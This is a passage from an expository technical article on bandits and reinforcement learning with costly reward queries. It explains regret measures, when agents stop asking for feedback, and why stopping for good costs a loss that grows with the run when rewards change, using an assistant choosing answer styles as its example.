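# Agents that stop asking for reward feedback when rewards or environments change

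## Paying to see rewards, and the ways a world can change

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a number after each one (the reward), and uses those numbers to choose better actions later. The agent usually sees every reward at no cost. In active reinforcement learning, it sees the reward for the action it has just taken only if it asks, and each request, or query, has a cost (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020, *Active Reinforcement Learning*). If rewards never change, the best such agent queries for a while and then stops permanently. This leaves it badly placed if rewards do change, because it no longer receives the only signal that would show the change directly.

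### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit. A gambler plays one of K slot machines in each of T rounds. Each machine, or "arm", pays a random amount around its own mean, which the gambler does not know. To find out whether any other arm is better than the one that has paid best so far, the gambler has to play the others and risk earning less in those rounds. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014), Besbes, Gur and Zeevi trace the problem to Thompson's 1933 work on drug testing, where the arms are treatments.

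An assistant program, for example, might answer a thousand questions from one user, each either briefly or in detail. These two options are its arms. The reward is 1 if an answer was useful to the user and 0 if it was not, so a mean reward of 0.7 means that seven in ten answers were useful.

In a bandit, the agent's action in one round doesn't affect what it faces in the next. In a Markov decision process (MDP) it can, because the environment has a state that can change after each action. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment produces a reward and a new state. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) writes this as p(s′, r | s, a), the probability of next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a. Given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't matter. A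 policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

For the assistant, a state might include what the user has asked about and whether the user is already impatient. A curt reply then matters both for how useful it is and for the user's mood when they ask the next question.

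### A price on each rating

When the reward is hidden, the assistant can learn whether an answer was useful only by interrupting the user to ask for a rating, which is a nuisance. If each interruption offsets a fifth of the value of a useful answer, the query cost is c = 0.2.

Krueger and colleagues measure such an agent by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of someone who knew the best arm from the start and never needed to ask:

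Regret(T) = E( Σ (μ_best − R_t + c·Q_t) ), summed over rounds t = 1, …, T.

Here μ_best is the mean of the best arm, R_t is the reward of round t, whether or not the agent saw it, Q_t is 1 if the agent queried in round t and 0 otherwise, and E is the expected value. Schulze and Evans (2018) emphasize in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that if an agent does something bad without querying, it does not learn of the loss, but the loss still counts toward the total.

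This example shows how the two parts of regret trade off. Let detailed answers have a mean of 0.7 and brief ones 0.6. Suppose the assistant tries each style 50 times, asks for a rating every time, and then sticks with whichever style scored better. The 100 interruptions add 20 to its regret, and the 50 brief answers add 5, since each gives up 0.1 on average. If the assistant then settles on detailed answers, its regret stays at 25. If it settles on brief ones because of bad luck in the ratings, it loses 0.1 in each of the remaining 900 rounds and ends up at 115. With 50 yes-or-no ratings per style, it picks the better style about 85% of the time, so its expected regret is about 38. An assistant that never asked and chose a style by coin toss would have an expected regret of 50. One that asked after all thousand answers would lose 200 from interruptions alone.

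When c = 0, the problem is an ordinary bandit. Schulze and Evans point out that when c is large compared with anything the agent could gain from knowing more, the agent should never query and should act on its prior beliefs. Their motivating example lies between these extremes. In a trial of two cheap treatments, doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each further patient. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny, and at some point another evaluation is not worth the money.

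Other versions of the model vary the query cost or replace it with a limit. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, let the cost differ from one action to the next. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, leave query costs out of the regret and instead give the agent a budget of B queries for the whole run. Unused queries are worth nothing once the run is over, so the agent has to decide when to use them, rather than whether each one is worth its cost.

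Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the basic model makes two simplifications. The reward comes back at once, and the agent can ask only about the action it has just taken, so the assistant cannot wait until evening to ask about the answers it gave that morning.

In an MDP, the query cost applies only to rewards. The agent sees which state follows each action without querying, so it can learn how its environment works and use that knowledge to decide where a query would be worthwhile. Some rewards are not worth querying however low the query cost. Krueger and colleagues note that every game of chess visits the starting position exactly once, so the reward for that position cannot affect any choice of move. Schulze and Evans give a small example in which all paths run through the same corridor and fork only at the end, so the agent should query only at the fork. If the fork comes at the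 beginning, every reward along both branches affects the choice, and the agent should query everywhere.

These problems matter in practice because rewards often come from people rather than a sensor or a scoreboard, and people's time costs money and their patience is limited. Schur and colleagues contrast rating a short factual reply, which is cheap, with checking a long mathematical derivation or code, which may need an expert. People's preferences also change over time, which is part of the reason Li and Li give for studying paid feedback and changing rewards together.

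### What can change

The regret formula above uses a single μ_best, which makes sense only if the means stay fixed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of agents that adapt from their interaction history without retraining, classifies non-stationarity by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how directly the agent can observe it. For an agent that sees states for free but pays to see rewards, what changes largely determines how observable the change is.

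**Reward drift** means that the reward for the same action in the same state changes. For example, once a user has learned a subject, the detailed answers that used to help waste their time. People who work on data streams, where a program must label items as they arrive, call this real concept drift, a change in the probability of a label given the input. According to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), detecting it typically takes labelled data. The assistant's equivalent of a label is a rating, which it has to pay for.

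**Input shift**, called virtual drift in research on data streams, means that the agent meets different states than before, while the reward for each action in each state stays the same. For example, the user starts a new job and asks about tax law instead of spreadsheets. A detailed answer about tax law is as useful as it would have been last year, but the assistant may never have asked for a rating on one.

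**Changed dynamics** means that the same action in the same state now leads to a different next state. Suppose a brief answer earns 0.7 on average and a detailed one 0.6 when the user is in an ordinary mood, and any answer earns 0.2 when the user is impatient. At first neither style makes the user impatient, so brief answers are better. Then the dynamics change, and a brief answer to a user in an ordinary mood makes them impatient for the next question, after which their mood recovers. Always answering briefly now earns 0.7 and 0.2 in turn, or 0.45 on average, while always answering in detail still earns 0.6. The best policy has changed even though the reward for each action in each state has not.

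A plain bandit has no states, so reward drift is the only one of these changes it can have. In an MDP they can also happen together, as when the new job changes both what the user asks and how much time the user has to read.

Wibowo and colleagues give a finer list of five sources of change: the distribution of starting states, the way a state appears to the agent, the way the policy runs (on different hardware, for instance, or with rounded-off numbers), the transitions, and the rewards. They warn that the states an agent visits can also change merely because the agent has learned to act differently. For example, an assistant that switches from brief to detailed answers will probably get fewer follow-up questions from the same user. Movement in the surroundings is not always a change in this sense either. If obstacles shift by one cell at every step under a fixed rule, the dynamics stay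 the same until somebody replaces the rule.

### Sudden and gradual change

A change can be abrupt or gradual. A breakpoint is a moment when the reward distributions change abruptly. They stay fixed between breakpoints, so a run with two breakpoints is a sequence of three stationary problems. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) applies the same idea to MDPs, with one reward function and one transition function until a first change point, new ones until a second, and so on.

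The concept-drift framework distinguishes two kinds of slow change. In "gradual" drift, old and new conditions alternate during a transition period, and the new ones become more frequent, as when a user wants brief answers on some days and then on most days. In "incremental" drift, a single condition shifts little by little, as when a user's patience for detail shrinks slightly every week. If the days on which the first user wants brief answers are random, the average reward shifts slowly in both cases, so the distinction matters little for a bandit agent that optimizes average reward.

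Counting breakpoints works poorly for slow change, since a mean that slides a little in every round has a breakpoint in every round. Besbes and colleagues therefore bound the total distance that the means travel. Write μ_k(t) for the mean of arm k in round t. In each round, take the arm whose mean moves furthest before the next round, note how far it moves, and add these distances up over the run:

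Σ max over k of | μ_k(t+1) − μ_k(t) | ≤ V_T, summed over t = 1, …, T − 1.

The bound V_T is the variation budget. Four rounds with two arms are enough to see how it works:

| Round | Detailed | Brief | Largest move to the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | none |

The total is 0.5, so this run fits within any variation budget of 0.5 or more. But detailed answers remain the better choice in all four rounds, so an assistant that always gave them would lose nothing. The variation budget limits the harm that changes can cause, though many changes cause none.

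The budget also does not determine when the means change. Besbes and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two pairs of arms with the same budget of 3. In one pair, the means swing up and down in opposite directions over the entire run. In the other, the same swings happen in the first third, after which one arm gives a reward of 0 and the other a reward of 1 until the end.

### Static and dynamic regret

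When the arms' mean rewards change over time, the agent can be compared with the single arm that is best over the whole run (static regret) or with the best arm at each moment (dynamic regret). The two are equal when mean rewards are fixed. If each query costs c, that amount is added to either regret for every query made.

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions, and its two styles swap places halfway. Detailed answers have a mean reward of 0.8 and brief ones 0.2 for the first 500 questions, and the means are reversed from question 501 on. Leaving query costs aside, suppose also that the assistant learned early that detailed answers were better, stopped asking for feedback, and kept giving detailed answers to the end. On average, it gives 400 useful answers in the first half and 100 in the second, for a total of 500. Giving brief answers throughout would also produce 500, so no single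 style does better. The assistant's static regret is therefore zero, even though four in five of its answers in the second half are useless. An assistant that switched at the right moment would give 800 useful answers, so the dynamic regret of the one that didn't switch is 300. The assistant that switched would have a static regret of minus 300.

With 2,000 questions and the swap again halfway, static regret is still zero, but dynamic regret rises to 600. Besbes and colleagues note that the gap between the two benchmarks can grow in proportion to T, as it does here. The single-best-action benchmark comes from work on adversarial bandits, where an opponent may set the rewards, and a small regret against it doesn't guarantee a small regret against the best action of each round. Li and Li treat dynamic regret as the right measure for changing rewards because a single best action may itself do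 badly, as it does after the swap.

The swap uses a variation budget of only 0.6, because both means change by 0.6 in the same step and the sum counts only the larger change. If that 0.6 is instead spread evenly over the thousand questions, the mean reward for detailed answers falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the mean for brief ones rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The means cross halfway, and after that the regret from sticking with detailed answers grows from zero to 0.6 per question. The dynamic regret is about 150, half that of the sudden swap, and the static regret is still zero.

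The same two measures apply to MDPs, with policies in place of arms. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) describes static regret as comparing the agent with a single fixed policy. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses episodes of fixed length and sums how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy in each one. It also uses separate variation budgets for changes in the rewards and in the transition probabilities.

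## Why an agent stops asking when rewards are fixed

Krueger and colleagues argue that once an agent stops querying, it should never start again. If it does not query in one round, it enters the next with the same information and one fewer round left. Anything it learned from a query would then improve fewer choices, so a query that was not worth its cost before is not worth it in any later round.

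Suppose the assistant plans to answer question 40 in detail without asking for a rating, and question 41 briefly with one. It could instead answer question 40 briefly with a rating and question 41 in detail without one. Either way it asks for one rating and gives one answer of each style, so if the mean rewards are fixed, the expected total is the same. But in the second plan the rating arrives one question earlier, so the assistant can use it to change how it answers question 41. The second plan is therefore never worse, and repeating the swap moves every question with a rating ahead of every question without one.

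Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* without mentioning the time left. They consider any deterministic rule that decides whether to query based only on the rewards seen so far. A round without a query adds nothing to those rewards, so the rule gives the same answer in every later round. This argument doesn't require fixed rewards. Once an agent with such a rule skips a query, it never queries again, even if every arm changes. To start again, it would need some other input, such as a clock or a random draw.

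### Choosing the moment to stop

The argument doesn't determine how long the agent should keep querying. Schulze and Evans show that the best agent can in principle work this out by planning over its beliefs, which they treat as part of the state of an MDP. When the agent queries, it updates its belief based on the reward it sees. When it doesn't query, it sees no reward and its belief doesn't change. An exact solution exists for K arms with rewards of 0 or 1, but Krueger and colleagues put the number of belief states over T rounds on the order of T^(2K), which is about 10^12 for two arms and a thousand rounds.

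The usual shortcuts in reinforcement learning don't help. An "optimistic" agent acts as if uncertain arms were as good as they plausibly could be, and Thompson sampling draws one plausible world at random and acts as well as possible in it. Both plan as if they knew which world they were in, which leaves no reason to query rewards. As Schulze and Evans point out, such agents never query and never learn anything. A greedy agent, which queries only if one more query is worthwhile by itself, stops too early. Suppose the user has rated 50 answers of each style and found 35 detailed and 30 brief ones useful. One more rating can't reverse that order, so the greedy agent gives it no value, although another fifty ratings might well reverse it.

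The mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues looks further ahead. It compares the price of enough queries to change the agent's mind with the loss the agent risks by not asking. It starts by estimating m̂, the number of queries in a row that would bring the second-best arm's estimated mean level with the best:

m̂ = max{1, ⌈2 · min over i of ((N_i + 1) · d_i)²⌉}.

Here N_i is the number of rewards the agent has seen from arm i, d_i is how far arm i's estimated mean lies below that of the current favourite, the minimum runs over the other arms, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The agent queries if and only if

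c · m̂ < α · L,

where L is the loss it expects over all remaining rounds if it commits to the favourite now, and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

The assistant with 50 ratings per style has a query cost of 0.2 and 900 questions left. If it began by considering every mean between 0 and 1 equally likely, its estimates are now 36/52 = 0.692 for detailed answers and 31/52 = 0.596 for brief ones, so d is 0.096. Multiplying d by 51 gives 4.9, roughly the number of extra useful ratings that brief answers would need to catch up. The heuristic squares this number because the typical surplus from chance grows only with the square root of the number of ratings. Twice the square is 48.1, so m̂ = 49, and the total query cost of 49 ratings is 9.8.

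On the other side of the inequality, the assistant still sees about a 15% chance that brief answers are better. Averaged over everything it considers possible, committing to detailed answers loses about 0.0072 per question, or 6.4 over the remaining 900. With α = 1, the assistant stops asking because 9.8 is more than 6.4, but with α = 2 it would continue. Much earlier, after ten ratings per style with seven and six useful, the two sides were 0.4 and about 40, so the assistant kept asking.

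Once the assistant stops asking, no ratings arrive, so m̂ stays at 49 while L shrinks with every question. The inequality can become true again only if the run turns out to be longer than the assistant expected. Tucker and colleagues handle runs of unknown length by guessing a length and doubling the guess whenever the run outlasts it, keeping the old data. If the assistant first expected 1,000 questions, then at question 1,001 it would plan for 1,000 more. L would be 7.2, still too low for it to ask. At question 2,001 it would plan for 2,000 more, L would rise to 14.3, and the assistant would start asking again although no reward had changed.

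An agent that doesn't know when the run will end never permanently stops asking for rewards. According to *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021), if an agent keeps its regret low on every problem, its number of queries must grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. Logarithmic growth is enough when there is a single best arm, so the agent makes about as many queries between rounds 1,000 and 10,000 as between rounds 100 and 1,000. When several arms tie for best, the number of queries typically has to grow faster, because no amount of data can fully distinguish a tie from a tiny gap.

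Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on simulated bandits with 0-or-1 rewards over 10,000 rounds, with query costs of 2 and 50. It never quite beat the best rival at either cost, but it performed more consistently across both than the alternatives did. Two of the alternatives ignored the query cost and sometimes did badly. Tucker and colleagues compared the heuristic with their own rule on two arms with a query cost of 1. Their rule asks as long as a query lowers an upper bound on future loss by more than the query's cost. The heuristic committed to an arm earlier than their rule and chose the wrong arm much more often. It still did better when the run was short or the arms were nearly equal, because a wrong choice matters little in those cases. Their rule did better with larger gaps between the arms and longer runs.

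### Moving every query to the front

The results above concern the best agent or a particular rule, but Lemma 1 of Schur and colleagues applies to every policy for a bandit with paid observations and fixed reward distributions. For any such policy, however it mixes rounds with and without queries, there is a two-phase policy that queries in every round up to some stopping time and then plays one action without querying until the end. Whatever the means of the arms are, the two-phase policy's expected regret, including query costs, is no higher than the original's. The stopping time may depend on the rewards seen so far, and queries may cost more for some actions than for others.

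The proof builds the new policy around a simulation of the old one. The simulation goes through rounds 1 to T in order, with the same random numbers the original policy would use. Whenever the simulated policy queries, the new policy plays that action in the next real round, incurs the query cost and feeds the reward to the simulation. Whenever the simulated policy plays without querying, the new policy uses no real round and only adds the action to a list. The new policy therefore makes all its queries in consecutive rounds at the start of the run. It then draws one action at random from the list and plays it in all remaining rounds.

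For example, suppose an assistant requests a rating after every tenth of its 1,000 answers. Of its 900 unrated answers, 630 are detailed and 270 are brief, and each brief answer is worse by 0.1, so the assistant loses 27 on them. The two-phase version asks for ratings on its first 100 answers, using the same styles as the original's rated ones. It then draws one style at random from the list of unrated answers and uses it for the remaining 900. It has a 0.7 chance of drawing detailed and losing nothing, and a 0.3 chance of drawing brief and losing 90, so its average loss is also 27. The lemma concerns only this average, and the two-phase version is riskier. A sensible agent would choose a style based on the ratings, but the proof uses a random draw because it makes the two averages match exactly whatever the means are.

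The proof relies on fixed rewards when it passes ratings to the simulation. The original assistant got its seventieth rating at question 700, but the two-phase assistant gets it at question 70 and feeds it to the simulation as if it came from question 700. This is harmless if a detailed answer is as likely to be useful at question 70 as at question 700, because the simulation then makes each later decision with the same probability as the original. The final draw also relies on fixed rewards, because it counts a brief answer as a loss of 0.1 wherever it falls in the run.

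If the two styles swap places at question 501, the original assistant gets 50 ratings after the swap and can adapt to them. Its two-phase version stopped asking at question 100, so it is no longer a fair substitute, and its loss after the swap grows with every question. The lemma also covers only bandits in which every round presents the same choice. In an MDP, an agent may do better to save queries for the states where they matter, which spreads the queries over the run.

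### What asking costs over a whole run

Schur and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off, when each reward query carries a penalty, between exploring uncertain arms, exploiting the best one and saving on queries. Without a penalty, the assistant loses nothing by learning about detailed answers, the style it currently rates higher, and loses 0.1 each time it learns about brief ones. A penalty of 0.2 per query raises these losses to 0.2 and 0.3. A penalty of 50 would raise them to 50 and 50.1, which are nearly equal, so the assistant should choose the queries that best tell the styles apart.

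Krueger and colleagues describe this as a shift from keeping total losses low during learning toward identifying the best arm for later use. These goals conflict because an agent that rarely tries inferior arms has less evidence for its final choice. At moderate query costs, the agent has to balance both. Playing an arm that looks inferior without querying it is never worthwhile, because it gives up reward and teaches the agent nothing.

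A query cost also makes regret grow faster. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to √T in an ordinary bandit, but in proportion to T^(2/3) when each observed reward has a cost. Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to arms that are nearly equal. Telling two such arms apart takes many rounds. Without a query cost, each round spent on the slightly worse arm adds very little regret. With a query cost c, each reward the agent observes in those rounds adds c to its regret, however small the gap between the arms.

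Tucker and colleagues add the dependence on the query cost c and prove that no algorithm can have a worst-case regret that grows more slowly than c^(1/3) T^(2/3). They imagine a row of coins, one of which is more likely than the others to land heads, by an amount proportional to ε. To find it, an agent needs on the order of 1/ε² queries, which cost c/ε² in total. If it doesn't find it, it loses on the order of εT. The worst ε makes these two losses equal, which gives ε = (c/T)^(1/3) and a regret on the order of c^(1/3) T^(2/3). For c = 0.2 and T = 1,000, ε is about 0.058, the search takes about 290 queries, and both losses come to about 58. This calculation leaves out constants, so only the growth is meaningful. A run eight times as long has four times the worst-case regret, and a query cost eight times as high doubles it.

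A very simple algorithm achieves this rate. Take a standard bandit algorithm whose regret over n rounds is at most A√n, for some constant A, and let it see the first n rewards. Provided that its average regret per round doesn't get worse after that, the total regret is at most

c·n + T·A/√n,

which is smallest at n = (TA/2c)^(2/3). With A = 1 and the assistant's numbers, that means 184 queries and a bound of about 111, against a certain cost of 200 for asking after every answer. Tucker and colleagues call this method Fixed-N because n depends on nothing the agent observes. Their adaptive method, Worth-it-Width, also stops when the best arm is clear or when the largest plausible gap falls below a threshold of order (c/T)^(1/3). Below that width, committing to the wrong arm is cheaper than finding out which is right.

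Schur and colleagues obtain a better bound when arms have different query costs. For K independent arms, their bound grows with the cube root of the sum of the query costs, while they report that the earlier bound grows with K^(2/3) times the cube root of the highest cost. If nine arms cost 1 to query and a tenth costs 10, these factors are about 2.7 and 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithms. In simulations with 50 arms and 2,000 rounds, their two algorithms had lower regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width. Some of that advantage comes from the test problems, because similar arms had similar rewards and their algorithms exploit this similarity, while Worth-it-Width doesn't.

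Worst-case rates describe problems in which the gap shrinks as the run gets longer. If the gap is fixed and one arm is clearly best, regret need only grow with the logarithm of T. Schur and colleagues show that in long runs each inferior arm contributes regret in proportion to (gap + c)/gap², and the best arm in proportion to c/gap², where its gap is the distance to the runner-up. For the assistant, with a gap of 0.1 and a query cost of 0.2, brief answers contribute 30 and detailed ones 20. Without the query cost they would contribute 10 and 0, so the query cost multiplies the long-run total by five.

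Querying too little or too much increases regret. Merlis and colleagues prove that until an agent has queried an inferior arm often enough, it keeps playing that arm in a fixed fraction of rounds, so its regret grows in proportion to T. They also show that if an agent keeps querying needlessly, its regret is proportional to T at any fixed query cost, however small.

### When a mean takes a random walk

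Now suppose the mean of one arm takes a small random step after every round. With each round that the agent doesn't query, its estimate of that mean becomes more out of date, while the time left still shrinks as before. Whether a query gains or loses value over those rounds depends on which effect is stronger.

A calculation with one known and one unknown arm can show this. It is an illustration, not a published result. Let brief answers have a mean of 0.6 that never changes and that the assistant knows. Let the mean of detailed answers change after each question by a normally distributed step with standard deviation s = 0.01. Ratings are now scores that scatter around the mean with standard deviation σ = 0.5. The assistant knows s and σ, and its belief about the current mean of detailed answers is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. During silence, m stays where it is, since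 steps up and down are equally likely, but v grows. After u questions without a rating,

v = v₀ + u·s².

Let m be 0.7, so that the assistant answers in detail. One more rating can help only if it pushes the estimate below 0.6 and makes the assistant switch. Before the rating arrives, the estimate that will follow it is normally distributed around 0.7 with standard deviation

w = v / √(v + σ²).

If the new estimate falls below 0.6, switching gains the difference on every remaining question, because on a random walk the latest estimate is also the best forecast. Averaged over all possible ratings, asking once and then staying silent gains

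n · [w·φ(g/w) − g·Φ(−g/w)],

where n is the number of questions left, g = 0.1 is the lead of detailed answers, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose the assistant last asks for a rating at question 500 of 2,000, when the variance is v₀ = 0.005. With these values of s and σ, the variance could not get much lower even if the assistant asked every time. The price of a rating is still 0.2.

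| Questions since the last rating | Standard deviation of the belief | Questions left | Value of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 1,500 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 1,400 | 0.003 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 1,300 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 1,000 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 500 | 15.7 |
| 1,400 | 0.38 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 1,497 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.17 |

If s were zero, the belief would stay as narrow as in the first row, and a rating would be worth practically nothing for the rest of the run. With s = 0.01, after about 175 silent questions a rating is worth more than the 0.20 deducted for asking. Asking once at question 700 gains 0.40 on average for that deduction, so staying silent to the end is not the best policy. The value of a rating peaks at about 16, then falls as time runs out, and with three questions left a rating is again not worth asking for.

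The table understates the value of asking because, like the greedy agent, it counts only one rating. After 100 silent questions, one rating is worth 0.003, but five in a row are worth about 1.5 and cost 1.0. The best agent may therefore start asking again earlier than the table suggests, and ask several times before it stops again. To find the exact moment, it would also have to plan all its later queries. If it had settled on brief answers, each rating of a detailed one would cost more than 0.2, because it would also have to give an answer it expected to be worse.

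### Proofs for restless bandits

Researchers call a bandit "restless" if its arms can change while nobody plays them. Guha, Munagala and Shi (2007) note in *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* that finding even a roughly optimal policy for restless bandits in general is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Existing proofs therefore cover special cases.

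*Optimal Policies for Observing Time Series and Related Restless Bandit Problems* (Dance and Silander, 2017) studies the problem closest to the random-walk example. An agent tracks a quantity that follows a random walk and can make a noisy observation of it in each round, at a cost. It tries to minimise the sum of its observation costs and the variance of its estimate, with later rounds counting for less. Dance and Silander prove that the best policy is to observe whenever the variance exceeds a fixed threshold. In one of their examples, the variance grows by 1 in every round without an observation, each observation has a noise variance of 10, and the threshold is 5. Starting from a variance of 5.5, an observation brings it down to 3.9. The agent then skips two rounds, observes, skips one, observes, and skips two again, and it never stops observing for good.

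The threshold rule seems obvious, but it can't be proved in the standard way, by showing that the advantage of observing over not observing always rises with the variance. Dance and Silander give a counterexample in which the advantage falls over some ranges of variance, although it changes sign only once. They had to prove the rule another way.

Unlike the assistant, their agent runs forever, so it never has too little time left to benefit from asking. It also incurs a loss from uncertainty itself, while the assistant incurs one only when uncertainty leads it to choose the wrong arm. The assistant could tolerate a much larger variance before asking if the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, so a threshold on the variance alone would not suit it.

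Even when rewards keep changing, an agent that has stopped asking may not start again. Dance and Silander's model also covers quantities that drift back towards a baseline, where each round multiplies the current value by a factor A below 1 before adding the random step. The variance then levels off at s²/(1 − A²), however long the agent goes without observing. With s = 0.01 and A = 0.99, it levels off at about 0.005. If the threshold is higher than that, the agent never observes again once its variance has dropped below it.

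Guha and colleagues study arms that switch, whether or not the agent plays them, between a good state that gives a reward and a bad state that gives none. The agent's belief about an arm depends on the state it last saw and how long ago it saw it. If a good arm turns bad with probability 0.02 per round and a bad one turns good with probability 0.01, an arm last seen in the good state is more likely bad than good after 46 rounds. The agent's best guess changes even without feedback, which did not happen on the random walk, so it may switch arms without asking. When playing an arm reveals its state, their basic method earns at least about half the best possible long-run average reward. They extend the approach to a version in which the agent must give up some reward to learn the state.

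These agents can start asking again because their models allow for change. If the assistant's model sets s to zero, v never grows and the assistant stays silent, even if the real mean of detailed answers falls to 0.2. If it received a hundred bad ratings anyway, it would attribute the difference from earlier ratings to chance and lower its estimate of a mean it still took to be constant. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of a change by how well a change explains the data, so a change with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. A small positive probability is enough to make the agent's uncertainty grow again. If it believes that the mean has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jumping to a new value in each round, then after 700 silent rounds it believes there is about a 50% chance that the mean has jumped.

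## What stopping for good costs once rewards move

An agent whose model assumes that rewards never change will not ask for feedback again once it stops. If another arm later becomes better, the agent loses the difference in reward in every remaining round, so its loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. The proof assumes only that the agent makes no more queries, so it holds however the agent learns or chooses arms.

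### Why the loss grows linearly

Suppose the same agent runs in two worlds that are identical through round s, with the same random numbers behind its choices and rewards in both. In the fixed world, the mean rewards then stay the same until the run ends at round T. In the changed world, another arm is better than the agent's choice by Δ from round s + 1 through round T.

1. Through round s, the agent sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it makes the same queries and plays the same arms.
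2. After round s the rewards differ, but the agent can learn this only from a query. Until it makes one, it has the same information in both worlds and acts the same way in both. If it makes no further query in the fixed world, it makes none in the changed world either.
3. An agent that made its last query by round s therefore repeats its choice for the remaining T − s rounds in both worlds. If its choice was the best arm, this costs nothing in the fixed world. In the changed world it costs Δ per round, or Δ(T − s) in total.

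When the agent stops may depend on the rewards it happens to see. Let P be the probability that, in the fixed world, it has made its last query by round s and settled on the arm that the change will overtake. Its expected dynamic regret in the changed world is then at least

P · Δ · (T − s).

If the change comes a fifth of the way through the run, the loss is 0.8·P·Δ·T, so doubling the length of the run doubles the loss. P is close to 1 for agents that do well with fixed rewards, because they make few queries and make them early. In the Fixed-N method of Tucker and colleagues, for example, the number of queries grows only as T^(2/3). With a query cost of 1 and T = 100,000, its formula (again with A = 1) gives about 1,360 queries, so the agent stops querying after 1.4% of the run.

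The loss is large only if the agent has probably stopped by round s, the change puts another arm ahead of the agent's choice, and the change lasts. If the other arm's lead varies over time, Δ(T − s) becomes the sum of that lead over the rounds after s. Rounds in which the agent's old choice is still the best arm add nothing to the sum.

Li and Li conclude that an agent with a query budget cannot leave arbitrarily long gaps between queries, because during a gap it cannot check whether its chosen arm is still the best.

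### A swap at question 20,000

Suppose the assistant answers 100,000 questions. Detailed answers have a mean reward of 0.6 and brief ones 0.4 for the first 20,000 questions, and then the two means swap. A rating costs 1, the value of one useful answer. With Fixed-N, the assistant collects about 680 ratings per style, which makes it practically certain to settle on detailed answers. It keeps giving them after the swap and loses 0.2 on each of the remaining 80,000 questions, 16,000 in total.

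Leaving aside the short learning phase, the assistant gives about 44,000 useful answers, while switching at the right moment would give 60,000. Choosing a style at random for every answer would give 50,000, so the assistant does worse than one that never learned anything. Its static regret is 12,000, because brief answers throughout would have given 56,000. Random choice is also the only kind of protection available without queries. An agent that mixes the two styles equally loses 0.1 per question compared with always using the better style, or 10,000 over the run, whether or not the means swap.

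Another assistant goes through the same learning phase but then asks for one rating in every 100 questions, alternating between the two styles. It needs ratings for both. If it asked for ratings only on detailed answers, their mean would fall to 0.4, the same as the mean it remembers for brief ones, and it would have no reason to prefer either. This example assumes that 100 ratings after the swap, 50 per style, are enough to detect the change, that the assistant then switches at once, and that it never switches by mistake. In practice, the number of ratings an agent needs depends on the size of the change and on how many false alarms are acceptable.

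Under these assumptions, the swap goes undetected for 10,000 questions, which causes a loss of 1,990. Ratings add 1,000 to the loss over the whole run. Outside those 10,000 questions, half of the rated answers are in the worse style, which adds another 90.

| Assistant | Loss if nothing changes | Loss if the styles swap after question 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops asking for good | 0 | 16,000 |
| One rating per 100 questions, 100 needed to see the swap | 1,100 | 3,080 |
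| One rating per 100 questions, 500 needed to see the swap | 1,100 | 11,000 |

If nothing changes, the extra ratings waste 1,100, of which 1,000 is for the ratings and 100 is for 500 brief answers given only to be rated. If 100 ratings are enough to reveal the swap, asking is worthwhile when the probability of a swap is more than about 8%. At 8%, the assistant that doesn't ask expects to lose 1,280, and the one that asks expects to lose about 1,260.

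Asking at a fixed rate, however, works poorly over long runs. At one rating per 100 questions, the waste is 0.011 per question, so the total also grows in proportion to T. To avoid a linear loss in both worlds, the agent must ask less and less often as the run gets longer, without ever stopping for good. This is possible, but no algorithm can do it without some loss.

### The price of low regret in a fixed world

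The classic result on this loss concerns ordinary bandits, where the agent sees the reward of every arm it plays. In *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, Garivier and Moulines (2008) show that for any policy with expected regret R over T rounds in a fixed world, there is a world with at most two breakpoints where its expected regret is at least a constant times T/R. Lower regret in the fixed world therefore raises the minimum regret in the changing one.

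A simplified version of the proof shows why. Suppose that over 100,000 questions, a policy gives one brief answer in every block of 2,000, or 50 in total, and answers in detail otherwise. Every answer now comes with a free rating. If the mean reward stays at 0.6 for detailed answers and 0.4 for brief ones, the policy's regret is 50 × 0.2 = 10. Now suppose instead that the mean for brief answers rises to 0.8 during one of these blocks and then falls back to 0.4.

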